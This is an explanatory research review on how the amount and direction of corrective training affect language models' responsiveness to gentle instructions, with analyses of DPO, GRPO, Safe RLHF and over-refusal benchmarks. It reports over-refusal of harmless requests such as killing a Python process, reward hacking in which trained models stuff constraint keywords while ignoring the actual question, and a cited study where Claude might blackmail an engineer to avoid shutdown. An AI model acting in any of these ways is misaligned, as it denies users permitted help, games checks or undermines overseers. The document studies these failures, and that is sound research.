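The OLMo-3 family of open models includes copies from each stage of training. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, measured how easily these copies could be steered towards or away from honesty on moral dilemmas. In the branch trained for chat and safety, the score was 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end. In the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4.

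The first branch looks like a steady decline under further correction, but the comparison provides little evidence about gentle instructions. Clark steered the models by attaching a small trained component that alters their weights, not by changing the wording of a request. A model could resist this kind of steering and still follow polite requests.

The scores are also tiny, ranging from 0.3 to 6.4 apart from the base model, which had received none of this correction and scored zero. The method's results typically varied by about as much, 5 to 7 points, depending on the random starting point of training. Clark suggests that safety training makes models harder to steer and that reasoning training preserves steerability, but chance could easily produce these differences.

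### How far the effect spreads

In Dierking's experiment, the effect of one-sided training spread to subjects that were missing from the training data, and eventually to free-form answers. But the researchers tested each model only on the dimension they had trained. They didn't check, for example, whether a model trained to defer to authority had also become harder to steer when planning a holiday. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models became less responsive in general or only on the dimension they were trained on.

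Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's Claude models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the intended effects of training spread so little, the unintended ones may not spread far either, though side effects needn't spread in the same way as the behaviour that the trainers wanted. The team sees a great deal of such training, but the remark appears in a statement of research plans and concerns efforts to instil good character, which is a broader and vaguer target than one side of a two-way choice.

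Other work at Anthropic shows that alignment training can generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These were the most successful of many attempts, so they show what is possible more than what usually happens.

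Both observations could be right, since how far the effect of training spreads probably depends on the data and the method. If the effect is narrow, a chatbot whose training always favoured long answers might ignore "maybe keep it a little shorter" but still respond to an equally mild hint about tone. If the effect is broad, the chatbot might ignore the hint about tone as well.

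## Training in which correction depends on the instruction and stops when it is followed

Suppose raters prefer a short answer when the user asks for one and a long answer otherwise. The reward gap, Δ, stays the same size but changes sign with the instruction. Training adds βΔ to the log-odds of a short answer when the prompt asks for one and subtracts βΔ when it doesn't.

The table shows the earlier baseline model under different rewards, all at the same pressure (βΔ = 3). In the last row, the raters act on plain and forceful requests but treat a gentle hint as no request.

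| Reward during training | No cue | Gentle | Plain | Forceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Always favours long answers | 2% | 8% | 27% | 88% |
| Follows every request | 2% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Follows only plain and forceful requests | 2% | 8% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When the reward always depends on the request, heavy pressure makes the model more responsive. It follows a gentle cue 97% of the time and gives short answers without being asked only 2% of the time. Doubling the pressure changes these figures to 99.8% and 0.1%. For this kind of reward, the formula contradicts premise 3, that a model needs stronger instructions after heavier correction.

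The last row is more worrying, and perhaps more realistic. The response threshold settles at the mildest wording that the raters treat as a request. Hints below that level work less well than before training, because the raters mark down short answers they think nobody asked for. If the training data contain no hints at all, the formula leaves the 62% unchanged, and the real result depends on how much training on one wording changes the response to another.

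### Rewards from an automatic check

Developers can make a reward depend on the instruction fairly easily when a program can check the answer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues added constraints to ordinary requests, such as a keyword to include or a limit on the number of sentences. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a short program rewarded those that met the constraints. One prompt might set a minimum length and the next a maximum, so no fixed habit would earn the reward every time.

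The team tested the trained models on IFEval, whose 25 kinds of constraint appeared in training, and on IFBench, which has 58 kinds not used in training. They also used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. The table gives scores for a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The last column comes from a run that also rewarded general answer quality.

| Test | Before | Checked constraints only | Constraints and quality |
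|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Correction made this model more responsive to explicit instructions, including kinds it had not been trained on. Its score on IFBench's word-level constraints rose from 7% to 48%. But the skill didn't fully carry over, even when only the numbers in an instruction changed. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on that lower range.

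The fall in AlpacaEval 2 reflects a drawback of this training. One trained model received a maths problem about a flower shop, with instructions to include certain keywords and write at least 972 words. It repeated the keywords over and over. The reward depended on the constraints but not on the rest of the request, so ignoring the maths problem did not lower it.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. On average across five set-ups, training raised compliance on IFBench from 27% to 45%, but a judge's rating of how well the models answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Ratings fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model already met the constraint before training, so the loss did not come only from fitting in constraints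 that the model used to miss. Something similar happens in leading models. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a question that it answered well without the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues also varied the corrective pressure by training their smallest model with seven strengths of drift penalty, where a weaker penalty lets training change the model more. With a very weak penalty (0.001), compliance rose from 22% to 41% and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16. With the strongest (0.05), compliance reached only 23% and quality stayed at 3.98. Heavier pressure made the model follow the checked part of the prompt more and the unchecked part less, as one would expect if the direction of the reward matters more than the amount of correction.

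Both teams reduced the problem by rewarding more of what the user had asked for. Pyatkin and colleagues' quality reward restored most of the AlpacaEval score but eliminated most of the gain on IFBench. Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus to compliant answers that the original model scored as plausible replies to the request without its constraints. They set an upper limit on plausibility because rewarding it without one led to long, repetitive text. With the limit, compliance averaged 35% and quality 4.6. Quality was slightly higher than before training, and compliance was clearly higher.

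### Training that rewards only the right answer

Much recent training teaches models to reason at length about maths or programming problems, and rewards them if the final answer is correct. This reward does not depend on instructions about length or format, though it does not work against them either.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems, each with one to three added constraints, such as using no commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 51% of the problems. The researchers conclude that training for reasoning weakens instruction following.

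Their before-and-after comparisons only partly support this. Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints on 16% of problems before training, 8% after fine-tuning on long worked solutions, and 10% after reinforcement learning alone. The other three models started at 10% or lower, and no version of the training changed their scores by much more than 2 points, or about nine problems. All but one of these small changes were drops, so the effect may be real, but these models' scores were already low and could not have fallen far.

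Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer, perhaps because more text separated the instruction from the answer. When the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 44% to 59%, though its share of correct answers fell from 70% to 64%. The model may have needed a more forceful instruction, which repetition can provide, but the repeated constraint was also closer to the answer. Moving the constraint to the end without repeating it would show whether repetition or position helped.

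*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models obey instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. The best open model complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance was lower on harder tasks. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), most existing work documents these failures when evaluating models, which makes it hard to tell what role training plays.

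Reasoning does not always make models worse at following instructions. Yoon and colleagues report that two Qwen3 models, before any further training, did better with reasoning on than off on all nine measures from three broader tests of instruction following. Pyatkin and colleagues also got their best results on unfamiliar constraints by training base models to reason before answering, with a reward for meeting the constraints. The decline in MathIF may therefore come more from a reward that ignored instructions, or from very long reasoning, than from reasoning in general.

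### From explicit orders to mild wording

Training on explicit constraints would help with gentle steering only if the skill carried over to milder wording. Neither Pyatkin's team nor Yoon's tested this. The nearest evidence comes from the three broader tests, in which judges mark answers against requirements that a program can't easily check.

After training on checked constraints alone, Yoon and colleagues' models beat their untrained versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Scores for format, the measure closest to the training, rose in four of the five set-ups, but scores for constraints on meaning fell in all five. The strongest model, the larger Qwen3 with reasoning on, still improved on six of its nine measures.

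The marks also depended on how well the models answered, so these results don't show that the models had stopped responding to softer requests. When the researchers added the bonus for plausible answers, the trained models won 40 of the 45 comparisons, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from poor content.

Researchers could run a direct test by rewording the existing training prompts at several levels of force, training on some levels and testing on the others. The test would be easy to run because the checking program needs only the answer and the limit. It can score answers to "maybe keep it under a hundred words" as easily as answers to "Use fewer than 100 words". For requests that a program can't check, *STAIF* (2026) proposes a separate stage of training on preferences, while *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has a model mark each item on a checklist, so that a partly compliant answer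 earns part of the reward.

How far training carries over may also depend on whether the examples include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it first on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

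More distant examples worked better still. The team trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas did, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. The amount of correction therefore did not decide the outcome.

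The team measured misbehaviour, not how readily Claude follows a hint. The more successful examples may also have been better in ways other than giving reasons, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Still, the result suggests trying training examples that explain why a hint matters, such as that someone reading on a phone will find a short reply easier. This might teach a more general responsiveness than thousands of exercises in counting words.

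### Release in DPO and GRPO

DPO corrects the model less on a pair of answers as the model learns to rank them correctly, because each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−m). The margin, m, measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The scaling factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2 and 0.007 when m reaches 5. If the model moves the wrong way, to m = −2, the factor rises to 0.88.

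With a looser restraint, the log-odds between the two answers must shift further before the weight falls. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, m is β times this shift, and a larger β means a tighter restraint. The weight falls to 0.007 after a shift of 10 log-odds units when β = 0.5, but only after a shift of 50 when β = 0.1.

The correction can also ease even if the model rarely gives the preferred answer. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers can grow because the rejected one has become very unlikely.

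Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Pyatkin's and Yoon's teams used, can stop correcting the model altogether. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

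Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when answers are scored 0 or 1, the group's standard deviation also sets the size of the whole update for that prompt. The table shows this for groups of eight answers.

| Failures | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each success | Size of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
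| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all eight answers succeed, the advantages are zero, so the reward produces no update from them. If training includes a drift penalty, only that penalty still changes the model, moving it back towards the starting model.

Before that point, each error gets a harder correction as errors become rarer, but the whole update for the prompt shrinks. When half of the answers fail, each failure has an advantage of −1 and the update is 0.50. When only one of eight fails, its advantage is −2.65 and the update is 0.33. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards as a source of bias, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that it inflates the advantages on prompts that the model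 has almost mastered. Without this division, the update would shrink faster, from 0.25 to 0.11.

Corrections also become less frequent. A model that follows an instruction 95% of the time will follow it in all eight answers in about two-thirds of groups, and those groups cause no correction.

GRPO also stops correcting the model when every answer in a group fails, which is when a horse trainer would increase the pressure. Bay and Yearick estimate that, for a large collection of maths problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Gentle requests could have the same problem, since the imaginary model with a raised threshold follows them only 8% of the time and about half of its groups would contain no success to learn from. GRPO can strengthen the response to a hint only if the model already follows it sometimes.

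### A penalty that rises and falls

Some algorithms deliberately escalate. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The language model then learned to maximise the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score. The multiplier λ changed during training according to the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α·λ_old·J

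where J is how far the average harm score is above the permitted limit, and α sets how fast λ changes. While harm exceeds the limit, J is positive and λ rises. When harm falls below the limit, J becomes negative and λ falls. If α is 0.04 and J stays at 2, for example, λ goes from 1 to 1.08, 1.18 and 1.30 in three steps, growing faster as it gets larger.

The training increases the pressure on the model until it responds and then eases off, much as a rider does with a horse. After three rounds, the share of answers that people marked as harmful had fallen from 53% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful.

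Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive penalty with seven constant ones, from 0.01 to 100. High constant penalties made the model less harmful but also less helpful, and low ones did the reverse. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive penalty. Escalation with release therefore worked better than constant pressure, which counts against premise 4, that escalation makes the loss of responsiveness worse. This evidence is only indirect, because the team didn't test how mild an instruction the model would follow and didn't match the total amount of pressure between the adaptive and constant penalties.

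The adaptive multiplier can be slow to fall after the model begins to comply. It accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising until they end and peaks just as compliance begins. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes this lag, which closely resembles late release, in reinforcement learning outside language models. The violations and the multiplier rose and fell in cycles, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. Making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and to how fast it was changing damped the swings.

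Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the adaptive multiplier makes training unstable. They prefer a constant penalty that applies only while average harm is above the limit, so the pressure is steady and stops as soon as the limit is met. People preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. However, the team also replaced the model that scores harm, so these results don't establish which kind of penalty is better.

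### Late release and misplaced credit

If a rider releases the reins late, the horse may connect the relief with whatever it is doing at that moment. Language model training has a related problem called credit assignment, which is working out which part of an answer earned the reward.

Safe RLHF gives the reward only at the last token, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a user asks for a short solution to a maths problem, and the model gives a short one with an arithmetic mistake. If the checker scores only the final result, training discourages the brevity as well as the mistake.

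The delay matters less for a language model than for a horse, because the training algorithm has an exact record of the answer and can adjust the probability of the first token as easily as that of the last. Many errors in assigning credit also cancel out over thousands of answers, since some short solutions will be right and some long ones wrong. Researchers can reduce the remaining errors by judging smaller parts of each answer. For example, *GAW-PO* (2026) modifies DPO to give each token of a rejected answer its own weight between 0 and 1.

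Errors that always favour the same behaviour don't cancel out. Pandit and colleagues give examples from the earlier Safe RLHF harm model. A user writing a book asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. The harm model scored this answer as unsafe, which they attribute to its sensitivity to keywords. It also scored as unsafe a firm refusal that contained the words "dangerous and unethical". Training on such scores would correct a model for giving safe answers.

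GRPO's original formula has a similar fault. It divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, so it penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, whatever length the user asked for. Such errors make training that was meant to depend on the instruction partly one-sided, so they are more likely than delay alone to make a model ignore requests.

The comparison with riding also fails in a more basic way. Releasing the pressure reinforces a horse's response, but GRPO reinforces nothing when it stops updating the weights. The model learned earlier, when the algorithm raised the probability of the successful answers. Stopping promptly only prevents training from pushing the model further in the same direction.

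### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers have run parts of an experiment that could settle much of this. Dierking and colleagues trained models with a one-sided reward at several constant pressures, but tested them only with forceful instructions. Yoon and colleagues varied the pressure with a reward that depended on the instruction, but tested their models on explicit constraints. Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive penalty with constant ones, but measured helpfulness and harm.

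A fuller experiment could use answer length, which a program can measure. Some copies of a model would get an instruction-blind reward that always favours long answers. Others would get an instruction-dependent reward that favours whatever length the user asks for, and long answers when the user doesn't specify a length. For each kind of reward, some copies would train with a constant penalty for answers of the wrong length. For the rest, the penalty would rise steadily from 0.2 to 1.8 times that strength, keeping the average the same.

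All the runs should then finish with the same long period at the constant strength. In the formula for ideal training, the end point depends on the final reward and restraint, not on the path there. Without a shared final period, the escalating runs would end under a heavier penalty, which alone might explain any difference. The researchers should also report how far each model drifted from its starting point, because the same average penalty can push harder in one run than in another if the models make their errors at different times.

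If only length is scored, standard GRPO would cancel the escalation, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doubles when the penalty doubles. The experiment would need a version of GRPO without that division.

The training requests should range from hints to orders in capitals. The test should cover the same range, plus a condition with no cue, using new questions and several new phrasings at each level. The test should also include requests for long answers as well as short ones, and for something unrelated, such as a friendlier tone. An extra set of model copies trained only on plain requests would show how far the skill carries over to hints.

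The table shows how often the models would follow a gentle request for a short answer under each hypothesis. The predictions are for the baseline model, which follows 62% of such requests before training, with a final pressure of βΔ = 3.

| Hypothesis | Blind reward, constant | Blind reward, escalating | Dependent reward, constant | Dependent reward, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direction of the reward matters | 8% | 8% | 97% | 97% |
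| Any heavy correction makes models less responsive | Below 62% | Below 62% | Below 62% | Below 62% |
| Direction matters, and escalation does further harm | 8% | Below 8% | 97% | Below 97% |

The other requests would help distinguish a habit from a more general loss of responsiveness. If only the direction of the reward matters, requests for long answers or a friendlier tone should work at least as well as before, unless the effect of the training spreads. If heavy correction makes models less responsive in general, all of these requests should need stronger wording. If long training has damaged the model, the gain should also fall, so even forceful requests should often fail.

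In another set of runs, the penalty could rise until the model complied and then fall, as it does in Safe RLHF. If what works for horses works here too, models trained this way should respond to gentle requests at least as well as those trained with a constant penalty, and better than those whose penalty kept rising after they had complied.

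## Over-refusal after safety training

Training models to refuse requests for help with serious harm can also make them refuse harmless requests that look similar. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a frozen program, but the question shares most of its words with one about how to kill a person, which may come from someone planning a murder. If the training data contain many refusals of questions about killing people and no answers to questions about killing processes, a model can do well in training by refusing every request that contains the word "kill".

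Over-refusal is the best-known complaint about heavily corrected models. A higher refusal rate alone doesn't show that these models have become less responsive to what users want, though it might be a sign of that.

### Caution and discrimination

A model that refuses more harmless requests than before may have become more cautious or worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need its refusal rates on both harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

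Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates into one number. Suppose a model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score is above a cutoff, k. The scores of harmless lookalikes follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful prompts follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, the model refuses a share F = Φ(−k) of the lookalikes and a share H = Φ(d′ − k) of the harmful prompts. The normal score, z, reverses Φ, so z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cutoff:

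d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A larger d′ means better discrimination, regardless of the model's cutoff. The table compares a hypothetical model with two versions of it that have had more safety training.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses lookalikes | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 10% | 1.64 | −1.28 | 2.9 |
| More cautious | 99% | 25% | 2.33 | −0.67 | 3.0 |
| Poorer discrimination | 99% | 45% | 2.33 | −0.13 | 2.5 |

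The more cautious model refuses two and a half times as many harmless requests as before, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as it did, because only its cutoff for refusing has moved. The model that is worse at telling them apart refuses nearly half of the harmless lookalikes but no more of the harmful requests.

The one-sided training described earlier would mostly change caution if it raised the log-odds of refusal equally on every prompt. An increase of 1.1, for example, would raise refusal rates of 95% and 10% to 98% and 25%. A clear fall in d′ would therefore suggest that training had done more than push the model towards refusal.

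Small differences in d′ mean little when a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt. On a test with 200 harmful prompts, a drop from 199 refusals to 198 lowers d′ by 0.25.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, written by changing as few words as possible. Three of the researchers marked the answers by hand as full refusals, partial refusals or full compliance. The table gives the full refusals for three models and the d′ calculated from them.

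| Model | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5% | 14% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.7 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 refused the same share of unsafe prompts, but Llama 2 refused more than twice as many safe ones, so GPT-4 was better at telling the two apart. Mistral 7B almost never refused safe prompts, but it was the worst at telling them apart because it also complied with most of the unsafe ones. A low over-refusal rate is therefore a good result only if the model also refuses unsafe prompts.

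Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause is lexical overfitting, in which a model relies on particular words more than on the meaning of the whole request. They could not check this because Meta and Mistral had not published their training data. GPT-4 made mistakes on a narrower range of prompts, refusing about half of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, and very little else.

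### How much safety training is too much

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, directly varied the amount of correction. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response, usually a refusal.

Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. General ability didn't decline, with accuracy on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, at 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

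This is fairly good evidence for a narrow version of premise 3, that heavier correction raises the strength of instruction a model needs. More correction of one kind made the model worse at following a particular kind of harmless request. But the safety examples were nearly all harmful prompts, and the team suspects that the problem arose partly because they included too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The experiment also used a separate training run for each amount of correction, so it doesn't test escalation.

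Over-refusal can appear early in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) repeated the set-up with newer models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refused over 20% of harmless prompts that seemed toxic. In a smaller Qwen model, a tendency to over-refuse appeared early in fine-tuning, even on a prompt that did not look dangerous.

### Comparing released models

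*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test. The researchers had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal, then had three other models vote on whether the results were safe. From the resulting 80,000 prompts, the researchers picked out about 1,000 hard ones, which at least three leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts as a check.

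Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Most differences between models therefore looked like differences in caution. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of safe but hard prompts fell from 57% to 13% over three releases, but the last release refused only 62% of toxic prompts.

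A larger audit seems to contradict this. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03). The table shows results for four of the models on OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
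| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama 3 and DeepSeek could differ mainly in how cautious they are. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse than Llama 3 on both counts, so its problem is that it distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless requests.

Cui's team counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model that responded to a harmful prompt with harmless advice counted as safe in their study. Al Hasan and Biswas also included more small and regional models, which vary more in quality. Their two AI judges agreed well about over-refusal but often disagreed about which answers were unsafe, which could hide a real correlation.

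Neither correlation shows what further safety training does to a given model, because the models differ in many other ways. The trend within families is mixed. On the hard prompts in OR-Bench, refusals fell from 96% for Llama 2 70B to 3% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 91% for Claude 3 Opus to 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they rose from 10% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also much safer. The declines for Llama and Claude are hard to explain if refusals simply build up with each round of correction.

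### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful training examples. One example is a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents. Training the model to refuse it also links refusal to filing cabinets, offices and requests for step-by-step explanations.

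To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep everything else. The filing cabinet prompt became a question about retrieving the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts at three levels, each further from the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused them, before and after fine-tuning. The last column shows the results when harmless examples with helpful answers had 80% of the training weight.

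| Harmless prompt | Before | Trained on harmful examples only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Lightly paraphrased | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Some details dropped | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Reduced to a general request | 2% | 96% | 45% |

The model refused less often when requests were worded less like the training examples, as one would expect if it had learned to associate the examples' wording with refusal. But it could still refuse general requests at a high rate. In another run, which took its harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, the fine-tuned model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems.

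The researchers then replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones. Refusals of maths problems fell to 1%. On JailbreakBench, which has both harmful and harmless prompts, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 96% to 56%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 100% to 97%. The new model's d′ was about 1.7, compared with 0.4 before any safety training. The model trained with Alpaca refused every harmful prompt, which makes its d′ infinite, but the common correction of counting half a miss in 100 prompts gives about 0.8. Training on these prompts improved discrimination considerably, but a model that refuses 56% of harmless prompts is still of little use on those subjects.

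This fits the earlier finding that the direction of correction matters more than the amount. Training now includes some prompts mentioning a filing cabinet that are paired with a refusal and others that are paired with a helpful answer, so the model has to use the rest of the prompt to choose between them.

Why over-refusal can persist even when the training data include correctly answered lookalikes is less clear. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, suggest that the lessons interfere. Each training example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight in the model to make the target answer more likely. For a lookalike, let g′ be the gradient of the loss for a refusal and g the gradient for a helpful answer. If ḡ is the average gradient from harmful examples, a small training step of size η changes the log-odds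 of refusing the lookalike by about

η·⟨g′ − g, ḡ⟩

The angle brackets measure how closely two sets of weight changes align. If learning to refuse murder requests overlaps more with learning to refuse "kill a process" than with learning to answer it, each example of refusing a murder request also pushes the model towards refusing the harmless question. The team found this kind of overlap in Llama 2 7B. The harmful examples also pushed the weights in similar directions to one another, so their effects added up, while the effects of the harmless lookalikes were more scattered.

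The researchers also plotted the model's internal activity as it processed the prompts. Harmful prompts and lookalikes formed separate groups around layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers. The model may therefore have had information that distinguished the two kinds of prompt but not used it when choosing an answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in a two-dimensional plot. Still, training that countered both problems reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

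### Too sensitive, or too dull?

Over-refusal at first looks like the opposite of a hard mouth in a horse, because the model responds too much to a light cue, such as the word "kill", rather than too little. On this view, safety training makes the model more sensitive to alarming words, somewhat as painful shocks make rats startle more at a sound.

XSTest supports this reading, since many of its safe prompts differ from unsafe ones mainly in what the alarming word refers to. Xue's results fit it less well, because ordinary phrases such as "create a video" and "Can you help me" also triggered refusals, as did maths problems, which are not usually alarming. Refusals became less common as prompts got further from the training examples, which looks more like a learned response spreading to similar cues. The refusal of nearly all maths problems is closer to a general readiness to refuse.

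A model that has become more sensitive to one cue can also seem less sensitive to another. Suppose the log-odds that a model will explain how to kill a process are 3 before safety training, and that training makes the word "kill" lower them by 5. The log-odds are then −2, and the model answers 12% of the time. Suppose also that a clarification still adds 1.5 to the log-odds for each unit of strength, as it did before training. A gentle clarification raises the chance of an answer to 38%, a plain one to 73% and a forceful one to 98%. To the user, the model seems to have stopped responding to gentle steering, even though its response to the clarification has not weakened.

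Mild requests unrelated to refusal, such as asking for a shorter answer to a gardening question, would show whether the model had become less responsive to gentle steering in general. The same kind of test would work for a habit of writing at length.

### Does a clarifying sentence help?

When a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a process, the user's natural next step is to explain what they meant. If "I mean a process on my computer" is enough to get an answer, the user has only had to write one extra sentence. The comparison with a hard-mouthed horse, which no longer responds to light pressure on the reins, fits better when the user has to argue with the model.

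The nearest evidence in XSTest comes from 25 prompts that specify a harmless setting, such as one asking how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. Llama 2 fully refused 15 of them and partly refused 3. With the cautious system prompt that Meta originally supplied, it fully refused 24 and partly refused the remaining one. It often refused even though it had recognized the setting. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". GPT-4 partly refused one of the 25 prompts, and Mistral 7B answered them all.

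Without the system prompt, Llama 2 still answered 7 of the 25 in full but fully complied with none of the 200 unsafe prompts, so the stated setting seems to have helped a little.

Xue's experiment gives less reason to think such assurances help. The model trained on both kinds of examples refused 71% of the light paraphrases, including one about the filing cabinet that kept the word "legally". The next level of rewording dropped some of these assurances, and refusals fell to 64%. If the assurances had helped much, refusals should have risen. But the rewording also removed other details, so the assurances may have helped slightly while the loss of other trigger words helped more. Leading models also refused some OR-Bench prompts that contained assurances, such as a request for help accessing restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner". Cui's team selected its hard prompts because models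 refused them, so these cases show that assurances can fail but not how often.

A model has good reason to ignore some assurances, since a person who wants to steal data can also claim to have permission. Röttger and colleagues point out that if a fictional setting always made models comply, people could get dangerous instructions by asking for them "in a novel". But "I mean a process on my computer" changes what the user is asking for. A would-be murderer gains nothing by lying about this, because the answer will be about computers. A well-trained model should respond readily to such clarifications and be more careful with assurances that are only about the user's intentions.

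None of these experiments added a sentence after a refusal, as a real user would. A direct test would take lookalikes that a model has just refused and add clarifications ranging from a hint to an order in capitals. It would need a neutral sentence of the same length as a control, because any extra text might dilute the trigger words. It should also add the same clarifications to the harmful versions. If a mild sentence lowered refusals of lookalikes from 45% to 10% and left refusals of harmful requests at 99%, d′ would rise from 2.5 to 3.6, which would mean gentle steering was working well.

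### From refusals to safe completions

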